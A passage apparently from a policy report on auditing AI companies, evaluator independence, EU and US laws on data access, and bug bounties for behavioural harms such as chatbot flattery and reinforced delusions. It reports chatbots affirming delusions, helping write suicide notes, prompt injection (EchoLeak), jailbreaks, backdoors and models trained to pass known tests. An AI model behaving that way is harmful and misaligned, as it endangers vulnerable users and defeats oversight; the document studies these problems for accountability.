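Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set out a detailed version of the professional approach in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They argue that companies have good reasons to keep many safety details private, so publishing more is not enough for the public to know whom to trust. In other industries, auditors address this problem by reading confidential records and publishing conclusions that outsiders can rely on. An AI auditor would likewise check a company's safety claims and compare the company's systems and conduct with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

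The audit would cover the whole company, because an auditor who examines only one part can draw the wrong conclusion about the rest. The model in Neumann and Singh's workplace chatbot, for example, gave a reasonable answer to a misleading input. The auditor would look at deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and what Brundage and colleagues call "emergent social phenomena", such as chatbots helping people harm themselves, or people becoming addicted to AI.

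Each audit would receive an AI Assurance Level (AAL), a grade for how much confidence its conclusions deserve. AALs are different from the similarly named access levels of Charnock and colleagues, AL1 to AL3, which describe what an evaluator can see and do.

At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company, and their conclusions are mostly limited to a particular system. Brundage and colleagues regard this as the peak of current practice and recommend it as the baseline for all frontier developers, meaning those whose systems are at most a year behind the best. At AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, the auditor sees more private material, takes fewer of the company's statements on trust and assesses risks across the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out deception by the company about anything important.

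Suppose the maker of Lumen, the invented chatbot from the flaw report, claims that the chatbot rarely encourages delusions. An AAL-1 auditor might test the version the company supplied and read the company's internal results. An AAL-2 auditor might also interview staff and check how the company decided to release its last update. An AAL-4 auditor would need to be able to detect whether the company had supplied a more cautious model than the one its users get.

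Even a sound audit can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state its assumptions and to expire when one of them stops being true. If Lumen's maker began sending emotional conversations to a different model, an earlier finding about delusions would lapse until someone tested the new arrangement. They propose occasional deep reviews, extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and automatic monitoring for changes in the API's behaviour.

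Payment is a weak point, because a company that hires its own auditor can look for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties and cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. They also want urgent work on other ways to pay. Their strongest safeguard is an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies. Only policymakers could create it, so even the professional route depends partly on the state. Several of the paper's co-authors work at organisations that already evaluate AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, so they know the work well and would also benefit from a larger market for it.

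### The evaluators' own standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI systems, has written AEF-1, a standard whose full title refers to "minimum operating conditions" for independent evaluations. Evaluators complete a checklist to show whether they met these conditions. Under AEF-1, the company being tested must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest. Early adopters include METR and Transluce, a non-profit that has used the standard in an evaluation of chatbots and mental health.

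Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, found several gaps in AEF-1. Its checklist covers whether staff work for the company or its direct competitors during the evaluation, but not whether they recently left or have a job offer. In an assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with the company, and the answer to the employment question was still "No". The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, counts competing interests from the previous 48 months. AEF-1 also doesn't expressly ban a competitor from controlling an evaluator, although evaluators must disclose any stake a competitor holds in them.

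A few more questions on the form would close most of these gaps. Bak-Coleman also objects that an evaluator who depends on a company for access may soften a report in the hope of being invited back. This objection is harder to address because disclosure does not remove that incentive.

In September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies called for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access close to that of its staff. On 18 September more than 100 people, among them the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, responded with an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It sets five conditions:

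1. Evaluators are independent. AI companies do not own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and no payment depends on the findings.
2. Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with each other and with its staff.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and evidence, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact a report only for a limited time and only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety.
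4. Companies do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering results, and the funding continues after such results.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, including systems, data, tools, offices and private conversations with staff.

The fifth condition would let an evaluator read the router's rules and logs, which the AL1 to AL3 scheme leaves out. But the letter exempts sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties. A company could use that exemption to withhold the conversations in which a chatbot had done the most harm, and the evaluator would then have to rely on simulated users.

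The signatories describe embedded evaluation as a complement to wider access for independent researchers. The letter is not binding, and how well companies have kept to its conditions is a separate question. A company that dislikes the conditions can choose another evaluator or none, which is the main reason some people prefer a law.

### A legal right to data in Europe

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms and search engines, gives some researchers a right to company data. It applies to services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them as "very large". To get data that is not public, a researcher goes through four steps:

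1. The researcher applies for a specific project. The decision belongs to the digital services coordinator, a national regulator, in the country where the platform has its EU base. For many big American firms that country is Ireland. Researchers can also apply through the regulator in their own institution's country, which makes an initial assessment and passes it on.
2. The regulator vets the researcher, who must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose the project's funding and be able to keep the data secure. The data must be necessary and proportionate to the project, and the researcher must commit to publishing the results free of charge. If all this is in order, the regulator sends the platform a reasoned request.
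3. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It may do so only if it does not have the data, or if access would create significant weaknesses in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must also propose another way of providing access.
4. The regulator has 15 days to rule on the objection.

Under Article 40, a company can raise trade secrets as a problem, but it cannot simply refuse access. The regulator also decides who counts as a researcher, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic decide this themselves in their credit programmes. Article 40 still excludes some people. Southen, the artist whom Midjourney banned, could not become a vetted researcher without joining a research organisation.

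The research must help detect or explain "systemic risks" in the EU, or test the measures against them. The Act's list of these risks includes serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being, so a study of chatbots and delusion could qualify. The Commission's detailed rules, in force since October 2025, give examples of data researchers might request, such as records of what users saw, content moderation data and the results of tests on new features. A researcher might ask a chatbot company for its internal comparison of an old and a new model, which could show whether an update had made the product more flattering. Article 40 does not require the company to run the researcher's own experiment or lend out a copy of the system.

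A simpler procedure covers data that is public on a platform, and researchers at non-profit bodies can use it too. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers this kind of access. The procedure is of little use for chatbots because almost all conversations with them are private.

### Which chatbots Article 40 reaches

The Digital Services Act does not name chatbots, so Article 40 covers a chatbot only if it is, or is part of, a designated service. X, a designated platform, has built the chatbot Grok into its service. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok, which suggests that the law applies to a chatbot at least when it operates within a designated platform.

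ChatGPT is a stand-alone product. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature averaged about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, well over the threshold. In early 2026 the Commission was still assessing whether to designate ChatGPT. Article 40 would apply only if it does, starting four months after it notifies OpenAI.

The scope of a designation would matter as much as its date. If it covered only ChatGPT's search feature, it might exclude the conversation with the man who asks whether to confront his neighbours about the radio messages, since ChatGPT could answer him without searching the web.

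### When a signatory of the EU code can do without outsiders

The EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Companies can sign the code of practice to show that they comply. Signatories agree to have independent evaluators test each such model for these risks, in addition to running their own tests. The evaluators must have expertise in the risk, experience testing models and adequate security, and must agree to protect confidential information.

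The code lets a company skip outside evaluation in two situations. The first is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model whose risks are well understood. The second is when the company has searched early enough, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and still cannot find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, the company must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

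Both exceptions are reasonable, but someone has to check that the company qualifies for each. The second also depends on who counts as a qualified evaluator. The Commission's AI Office is working on a system for scoring evaluators' skills and independence. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, experts from 19 organisations discussed its proposal in July 2026. An evaluator should be free of the company's managerial, financial or operational influence. A public score would make it harder for a company to claim that it could find no suitable evaluator, or to present a friendly contractor as independent.

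After release, signatories also give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its chain of thought where one exists, and the version with the fewest safeguards. The exception for similarly safe models applies too. The code lists four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and large-scale harmful manipulation. Flattery that feeds one person's delusion does not fit easily into any of these, so Article 40, where it applies, is the more promising law for ordinary behavioural harm.

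### The FRONTIER Act

The United States has no federal equivalent of either European measure. Six members of the House of Representatives, three from each party, introduced H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill's referral to two House committees the same day and, as of early September, no later step.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create two kinds of check and require very large developers to undergo both.

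| | Large developer | Very large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue over 36 months | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| AI development spending over 36 months | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Who checks | A third party with no financial interest in the company, or the company in it | A verification organisation with a federal licence |
| Main question | Did the company follow its own safety framework? | Are the framework and the company's safety practices good enough? |
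| Frequency | Once a year | Continuing assessment, with a report at least every six months |
| Who receives the report | The company, which publishes a redacted copy | The government and the company at the same time |

A large developer's auditor and a licensed verifier would both have access to the records, systems and staff "reasonably necessary" for their work. The auditor might have to work on the developer's premises and accept limits on taking notes. Security rules for the verifier would have to be "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, and the verifier's report would have to describe any material limit on access.

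After a verifier's report, the company would have 14 days to explain how it planned to fix any problems, and the verifier would then have seven days to judge the plan. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model. A company that blocked access could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. Officials could order a new assessment to reproduce earlier findings.

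The company would publish each verifier's report within 30 days. It could redact trade secrets and details of its "risk-prevention mechanisms", among other things, if it described and justified each redaction. Those mechanisms might include much of what a researcher would want to know about a chatbot's filters. Federal officials and participating state attorneys general could ask for a review of a redaction that seemed too broad, but the bill gives researchers no such right.

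The FRONTIER Act also covers a narrow range of harms. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, certain crimes or cyberattacks by an AI acting without meaningful oversight, or an AI escaping control. This definition would exclude a chatbot that seriously harmed thousands of people in separate conversations.

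### California's bill on companion chatbots

Unlike the federal bill, California's SB 1119 addresses harms to children who use companion chatbots, products that people talk to for company. An earlier state law, SB 243 of 2025, already requires these platforms to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts. SB 1119 would require operators to undergo an independent audit within 180 days of new state regulations and every year after that, and to send a child safety audit report to the state's attorney general. It would also restrict advertising to children and designs that mislead them or their parents.

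The Senate passed the bill 39–0. It came before an Assembly committee on 1 July 2026, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). However, an earlier Senate committee analysis of *SB 1119* listed the Children's Advocacy Institute among the opponents, while Encode AI, an AI safety campaign group, supported it.

The attorney general would keep the audit reports confidential. That might make companies more candid with their auditors, but parents could not read the reports and researchers could not check the methods. Both American bills would give access to auditors the company hires. Of the laws and bills described here, only Article 40 lets researchers with their own questions ask a public authority for a company's data.

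### Who would pay

Opponents fear that the cost of audits would keep small firms out of the market. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors reply that small firms would be exempt. Co-sponsor Scott Franklin says the bill concerns only a "handful of companies", in a statement from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced it. The bill's thresholds support his claim. If verification cost a very large developer a hypothetical $50 million over three years, that would be at most 0.5% of its AI development spending in that time. The cost could matter more to a small maker of companion apps in California.

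Evaluators also need funding that does not make them dependent on the companies. According to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, philanthropy has helped so far but is too unpredictable to support a larger system. The plan proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum assembling the first members. This would make each evaluator less dependent on the company it tests. But the Forum is the companies' own industry body, so evaluators would still depend on the industry as a whole unless someone else controlled the grants. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to handle accreditation and funding.

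### Too few evaluators

Few people have the skills to audit a frontier AI company, and many of them work for one. Policy Gradients, a newsletter whose writers support the FRONTIER Act, argues that once the law guarantees work, former AI company engineers, insurance veterans and experts from government safety institutes will set up verification firms. The bill allows for a slow start by delaying its assessment requirement until at least a year after the government has licensed a verifier able to take on a client. Verifiers could also subcontract specialist work, and Congress would get a yearly report on whether the market had enough capacity.

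The argument is plausible, but the most likely recruits are the people whose independence is most in doubt. A strict cooling-off period would temporarily keep a former OpenAI engineer off OpenAI audits, when auditors were scarcest. Brundage and colleagues want both cooling-off periods and rapid growth. They suggest tiered accreditation and joint teams, which would let a child psychologist, for example, work on an audit without being an expert in model weights.

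In Europe, a shortage would weaken the rule itself, since a signatory that cannot find a qualified evaluator may go ahead without one.

### Exposure of secrets

Every additional person who sees a company's confidential material could leak it. Brundage and colleagues answer that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and the security firms they hire to attack their systems. An AI company could show its most sensitive records to a few members of the audit team, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. If even that were too risky, an AI system could summarise the material for the auditors. Secure enclaves, which are hardware that hides data from the machine's operator, might also help.

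The comparison with financial auditing works well for safety records, test results and staff interviews, which would be hard to turn into a rival product. It works less well for model weights, because a thief who copied them would have the model itself. But an auditor might not need a copy. The FRONTIER Act would let a company bar the annual auditor from copying or removing materials, and Article 40 requires a platform that objects to one form of access to suggest another.

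An auditor using AI-written summaries to rule out deception would first have to establish that the summaries left out nothing important, and the company might control the system that wrote them.

### Checks done only for form

An audit can satisfy the law while telling the public very little. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes a related point in its title, since an evaluator can work inside a company and still produce nothing useful. Apollo Research, itself an evaluator, welcomes employee-like access in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) but expects little from it if the findings don't influence decisions about the models.

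Brundage and colleagues respond by proposing that auditors choose their own measures, instead of confirming tests the company picked, and protect their criteria so that companies could not train for the test. Others would pay for independent checks on the quality of the audits. Apollo Research suggests organising the work around specific safety claims that an evaluator tries to verify or disprove, and reporting the results publicly. For Lumen, passing an audit of a claim such as "fewer than 1% of long conversations affirm a delusion" would mean much more than passing an audit of a promise to take mental health seriously.

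The FRONTIER Act gives verifiers a reason to report problems by putting their licences at risk. The government could revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to be inadequately safe, unless the verifier had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the company ignored.

But the bill would also protect licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed. The only exception is for deaths and serious injuries caused by the verifier's wilful misconduct, which a victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A verifier that had met its obligations under the Act and followed official rules could not legally be guilty of such misconduct. Few firms might take on the work without some protection, since one disaster could bankrupt them. But the bill's protection is so broad that a careless verifier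 would have little to fear from victims' lawsuits, and the quality of the checks would depend heavily on how willing the government was to revoke licences.

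## Whether bug bounties can cover behavioural harms

An audit lets a few approved people examine a company closely, whereas a bug bounty is open to far more people and the company pays only when one of them finds something. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already run bounties, so extending them to flattery or delusion might seem the cheapest way to get outsiders working on those harms. Cohen and Sherrets argue in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* that bounties can bring AI the continuous scrutiny they brought to ordinary software. Their employer sells bounty services, but the record of bounties in software security supports their argument.

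The companies have been more doubtful. In 2024 OpenAI's listing on Bugcrowd, a bug bounty platform, excluded model safety issues because they were not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed".

### What a bounty assumes

EchoLeak, the email flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is the kind of fault that bounties were designed for. It meets five assumptions:

1. The flaw is discrete. The assistant obeyed instructions hidden in an email.
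2. One demonstration proves it. If private data reaches an outside server once, the flaw is real.
3. People agree roughly how bad it is. Nobody defends letting strangers read a firm's files.
4. The company can patch it without changing much else.
5. Secrecy until the patch ships protects users, because attackers could use the details.

Flattery, reinforced delusions, emotional dependence and biased advice fail these tests in different ways.

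### Harms with no single bad reply

A bounty report normally points to one thing that the system did wrong, but in a long conversation there may be no single error to report. Common Sense Media (2025) found that chatbots often answered clear mental health prompts well in brief exchanges, but did far worse in longer conversations like those teenagers have. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports a similar pattern in tests of six major models by Mpathic, a Seattle company. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) describes "delusional spirals", in which the user's behaviour and the chatbot's reinforce each other over time.

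A delusional spiral is slow to reproduce. For *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), researchers wrote 30 messages from a stressed, isolated and sleepless man whose odd experiences grow into psychotic ideas, and sent one a day to each of fifteen models. A bounty hunter using this method would spend a month on each attempt, with no guarantee of a reward.

Emotional dependence is even harder to locate. A warm reply to a lonely person is usually a good one, and any harm builds up over hundreds of evenings of such replies. The harm also depends on the user. An international team that included the UK AI Security Institute built 30 user profiles around vulnerabilities such as depression and psychosis, and ran 810 simulated conversations with nine chatbots, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*. If the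 team spread these evenly, each chatbot had only three conversations with each profile, which is enough to find common patterns but not rare failures.

A single transcript may not reveal biased advice. Suppose a man and a woman with identical CVs ask Lumen, the invented chatbot from the flaw report, what salary to request. Its suggestions vary from run to run with a standard deviation of $10,000, and on average it tells the woman to ask for $2,000 less. Each answer looks sensible, and comparing one answer for each person wouldn't distinguish the gap from random variation. With 400 answers for each, the standard error of the difference falls to about $700 ($10,000 × √(2/400)), and the $2,000 gap becomes hard to dismiss as chance. To show the bias, a bug hunter would therefore have to submit an experiment comparing many answers.

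### Disagreement about severity

Bounties pay more for worse flaws, which requires some agreement about which flaws are worse. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026) describes an experiment in which three board-certified psychiatrists rated 360 AI replies to invented mental health messages. They often disagreed about which replies were safe, most of all when the user was suicidal or at risk of self-harm. The researchers then polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a conference, who split almost evenly.

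Follow-up interviews traced the psychiatrists' disagreements to their clinical training. One psychiatrist might want a crisis line in the first reply, while another might worry that it would end the conversation. Averaging their scores can favour a reply that neither would give. A company could publish its own standard and pay bounties for breaches of it, but a bounty hunter would then be proving that a reply breached the company's view of good care.

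There is no settled way to rate severity even for jailbreaks, which involve an attacker and a forbidden output. Anthropic acknowledged this in 2026 when it published a draft framework for rating jailbreaks and opened a reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model.

### Repairs that move the problem

Suppose users complain that Lumen lectures them when they only want to vent. Its maker trains it to be more accepting, and the complaints stop, but Lumen also agrees more readily with the man who hears his neighbours through the radio. The maker then trains it to question claims of persecution, and it starts to doubt a woman whose former partner really is following her. Each change fixes a real fault, but replaying the conversation that prompted it would not show the harm it causes in other conversations.

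Some fixes are also temporary. In *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, Luthra (2026) told models in mid-conversation to be honest with a simulated user who held delusional beliefs. The models pushed back, then drifted into agreement again within a few turns once the user returned to the subject. They criticised the same claims soundly when Luthra presented the claims on their own. The samples were small and most of the tests used one model, Claude Haiku 5.5, but the result suggests that a company that checks only the next reply may close a report too early.

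Anthropic's public bounty asks bug hunters to say nothing about a flaw until the company confirms in writing that they may. If the flaw is a leaking server, the wait ends when engineers fix it. But a model's tendency to flatter users may shrink over several generations without ever reaching zero, so there might never be a definite patch to end the wait.

### One transcript and 3,000 clean trials

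A hunter might send Lumen's maker a transcript in which Lumen tells the man to confront his neighbours. The transcript shows that this can happen, but not whether it took two attempts or twenty thousand, and a bounty gives the hunter no reason to count the failures.

The maker responds with 3,000 independent trials of similar conversations, and Lumen gives the dangerous advice in none of them. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)^3,000. For *p* = 0.1%, that is 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. A higher rate would make a clean record even less likely, so the maker can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. The hunter's finding can still be correct, since the rate may be low without being zero. (The 95% limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials when none of them fails.)

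Whether 0.1% is reassuring depends on how many people use the product. More than a billion people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). If each user of a product that size had one conversation a week, and 0.1% of those conversations went wrong, a million would go wrong every week.

That figure is too high for this example, because the trials concerned a man losing touch with reality, and most people ask about things like recipes and spreadsheets. A better starting point is OpenAI's estimate, reported in Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, that 0.07% of ChatGPT users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. That would be 700,000 people among a billion. If each had one relevant conversation a week, a rate just under 0.1% would still mean almost 700 cases of dangerous advice a week, or about 36,000 a year. Lowering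 the limit to one case a week would take about 2.1 million trials without dangerous advice. The true number could be far below the limit, or zero, but 3,000 trials can't show that.

How common the problem looks also depends on whether one counts messages or users. *Defining mental health use of AI* (epocrates, 2026) cites OpenAI's estimate for messages, 0.01%, which is one-seventh of the estimate for users. Kirgis and colleagues point out that outsiders have to accept both figures without being able to check them.

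The trials must also be independent, and simulated ones often aren't. The maker could produce 3,000 conversations by running 30 with each of 100 invented users. If the danger depends mainly on the user, finding no harm in those conversations would only put the share of vulnerable users at risk below about 3%, a much weaker claim than 3,000 independent trials would support. Even that assumes the invented users are a fair sample of real ones.

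The research most lacks data on how often harms occur. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes an August 2026 review that catalogued 22 types of harm from 119 papers on the mental health harms of chatbots. The reviewers concluded that it remained unclear how often bias and sycophancy occur and how they affect users.

Ordinary bounty rules would discard some of the evidence about behavioural harms. Anthropic's public bounty rewards only the first report of a flaw, and Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* exclude issues the company already knows about. This makes sense for a leaking server, because repeat reports add little to the first. But if a chatbot reinforces users' delusions, further reports from different kinds of users would help the company work out who is at risk.

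### What the current bounties pay for

In March 2026 OpenAI opened a public bounty for safety problems that do not count as security flaws. It pays up to $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. The largest rewards for testing how models respond are for work on biology. OpenAI has raised the top payment in a private programme to $50,000, and Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000. Both programmes reward universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that defeat a model's safeguards across a wide range of questions.

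Google started a separate AI bounty in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists the standard rewards, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* gives the overall maximum.

| Programme | Pays for | Excludes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI safety bounty (public) | Hijacked agents, harmful actions by agents, leaks of proprietary information, ways around account controls | Jailbreaks; content-policy bypasses without a demonstrable safety or abuse impact |
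| OpenAI biology bounty (private) | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a set biosafety challenge | Other subjects |
| Anthropic public bounty | Vulnerabilities in infrastructure and code | Jailbreaks, harmful content, hallucinations |
| Anthropic model safety bounty (by application) | Universal jailbreaks that extract detailed information on biological threats | Technical vulnerabilities, which go to a separate channel |
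| Google AI bounty (public) | Data theft, unauthorised changes to accounts, theft of model parameters, lasting manipulation of a victim's AI | Prompt injections, jailbreaks, alignment issues |

None of the five lists flattery, delusion, dependence or biased advice among the things it pays for. Google said it does not consider a bounty "the right format for addressing content-related issues" and directs people to the reporting buttons in its products. Anthropic takes reports of model safety problems by email. Someone who has documented a harmful pattern can report it to the company but is unlikely to be paid for months of work.

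OpenAI's safety bounty comes closest to covering behavioural harm. OpenAI (2026) may reward, case by case, a flaw outside its listed categories if the flaw offers a direct path to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The remediation requirement excludes most flattery for the reason OpenAI gave in 2024, since nobody can give the company a short list of steps that would make a model flatter users less.

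The programme also shows how a security threshold can mislead when applied to behavioural harms. Someone who reports that hidden text can hijack a user's agent must show that the attack works at least half the time. Reliability is a fair sign of how dangerous an attack is. But a report that a chatbot endorsed a delusion in one conversation in ten would fall short of the same threshold, even though that behaviour could harm a great many people at ChatGPT's scale.

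### Transluce's 50,000 conversations

On 31 August 2026, Transluce published the kind of study that these harms require. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations, with over a million messages, between users in crisis and 77 model variants from eight developers. The variants dated from May 2024 to July 2026. Transluce wrote 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, many of them deliberately difficult cases.

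Automated judges scored the conversations for 14 behaviours that Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Half of the behaviours have a well-understood effect on people in crisis. The effects of the others, such as helping with a story that may be about the user's own suicide, are less clear. Transluce checked the judges and the simulated users using several methods, including human labelling.

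OpenAI and Anthropic helped make the users realistic. They scanned their customers' chats over a set period and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, but no conversations, according to Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026). Those two companies and Google DeepMind also gave Transluce special access so it could compare the API with the consumer apps.

The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 did so in 69% to 82%. Transluce found almost no cases in which recent models endorsed or facilitated suicide, but they would still help when a user presented the situation as a practical task, such as writing a farewell note. Axios adds that a model may urge the user to seek support and supply the harmful material in the same reply. A company that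 responded to a complaint by adding a helpline number could therefore leave the harm in place.

The apps displayed banners with crisis resources but were otherwise not generally safer than the API. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that the apps flattered people more. Transluce could not test the older models in the apps because the companies had already removed them.

A bug bounty could not have produced most of the Transluce study. Each company's bounty covers only its own products, so nobody would have tested eight developers' models with the same 157 users. Bounty hunters submit failures, so there would have been no record of the conversations that went well, and none of the study's percentages could have been calculated. Hunters would also have lacked the usage patterns. Because bounties pay only for faults, they would not have rewarded Transluce's most encouraging result, the large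 improvement since GPT-4o.

If the study's 50,000 conversations were spread evenly, each variant had about 650. By the rule of 3, a model that never endorsed suicide in 650 conversations could still do so in almost one in 200 conversations of the kind tested. Fewer than 650 will have concerned suicide. The users were also too unusual for the percentages to represent rates among the public.

Transluce found that recent models were better at connecting people with human support. However, *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) describes later research, from October, which found that chatbots often failed to refer users to help even though they were good at spotting distress. The two results are compatible, since a model can improve a lot on GPT-4o and still fail often.

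Transluce has released its transcripts, simulated users and scoring rules, so outsiders can check the judges' decisions and run the conversations again on later models. Most bounties keep such material private. Participants in Anthropic's model safety bounty need the company's consent to reveal the test questions, or even a jailbreak it has already fixed. This secrecy is sensible for findings about biological weapons, but it would prevent other researchers from checking a finding about flattery.

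### Twitter's bias bounty

The best argument for behavioural bounties is a successful contest that Twitter ran at the DEF CON hacking conference in the summer of 2021. Entrants looked for bias in the program that cropped pictures in people's timelines. The program kept the part of a picture it predicted would draw the eye and cut away the rest. Twitter published the code, gave entrants about a week and offered a first prize of $3,500.

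Bogdan Kulynych, a doctoral student, won by generating artificial faces and altering them until the program scored them more highly. The higher-scoring versions tended to look younger and slimmer, with lighter skin. Other entrants found that the program tended to crop out people with white hair and favour Latin script over Arabic. Twitter's staff had already studied race and gender, but the contest produced several new lines of inquiry in a week, for less than a small research grant.

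Twitter dropped some of the usual assumptions. Entrants could submit a statistical pattern instead of a single failure, and they could discuss their results openly. Judges followed a published scoring guide that considered, among other things, how severe a harm was and how many people it affected.

The cropping program was also much easier to test than a chatbot. It always gave the same crop for the same picture, had no memory of the user and did one job. Entrants could run it on their own computers as often as they liked. Twitter also had a simple remedy, which was to stop cropping most pictures automatically, and it had largely done this before the contest began. A chatbot company can't do the equivalent, which would be to remove conversation from its product.

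### Which behavioural flaws suit a bounty

The Twitter contest suggests that a bounty can work when the bad behaviour comes from an identifiable part of the product. In the invented Lumen report, turning memory off cut the rate of agreement from 23% to 4%. Suppose the hunter found that the memory feature was saving "neighbours contact the user by radio" as a fact and inserting it into every later chat. The maker could stop it from saving such claims, and anyone could check the fix by measuring the rate again. That might well satisfy OpenAI's condition about discrete remediation steps, even though most of the conversations went well.

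Other candidates for a bounty include a crisis banner that never appears in Spanish, a setting for teenagers that switches off after an update, and a ranking tool that marks down CVs from women. The remaining 4% in the Lumen case is a poor candidate because it comes from the model's general tendency to agree. The maker would have to measure it across many kinds of users before and after each attempt to reduce it.

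Bounty hunters can still help with that kind of problem by finding harms that nobody thought to measure. Transluce discovered during its study that models would help with thinly disguised fiction about a user's suicide, and added this to its list of behaviours. During the research, a friend of Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, showed her suicide fiction that Claude had been writing for the friend. Researchers can't estimate a rate from a single transcript, but they can learn from it what to count. A company could pay a modest fee for a transcript that leads to a new test, without asking the hunter to prove how common the problem is or explain how to fix it.

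Measuring how often a chatbot fails requires a different kind of payment. If a company paid bug hunters more for higher failure rates, they would choose the users most likely to make the chatbot fail, and the measured rate would apply only to those users. The company could instead approve a test plan in advance and pay for carrying it out properly. A careful team that found no failures in 3,000 trials would then earn as much as one that found 300.

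## How much access a finding needs

Transluce compared 77 model variants by scoring their replies, without examining their internals. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) had argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a serious audit needs more than that. They wanted auditors to have white-box access and what they called outside-the-box access to documents, code, training data and the company's own test results.

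### What replies leave out

A chatbot accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so a tester has to guess which ones matter. Casper and colleagues point out that such guesses often miss backdoors, which are hidden triggers for bad behaviour. A tester who sees only replies can't distinguish a dangerous model behind a good filter from a safe model. A company that knows the test questions can train its model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the chatbot to explain its answers helps little, because language models' explanations tend not to match how they reached those answers.

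Auditors with white-box access can use gradients to find which changes to a prompt push the model towards a bad answer. They can also fine-tune the model to see whether safety training removed a harmful ability or only hid it. People without this access can still use some of these methods by developing an attack using the internals of an open model and then trying it on a closed one. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed this way.

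Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model adjusts its answers to suit users' politics. With replies alone, the auditor can only collect examples and look for a pattern. Access to activations lets the auditor train a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal state whether the user claimed to be liberal or conservative. If the classifier fails, the model is unlikely to be pandering to users' politics.

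That test would rarely rule out pandering by a modern chatbot, which has to keep track of what users say about themselves to hold a conversation. The classifier would usually succeed, but that would only show that the model could pander. The auditor would have to go back to the replies to find out whether it does.

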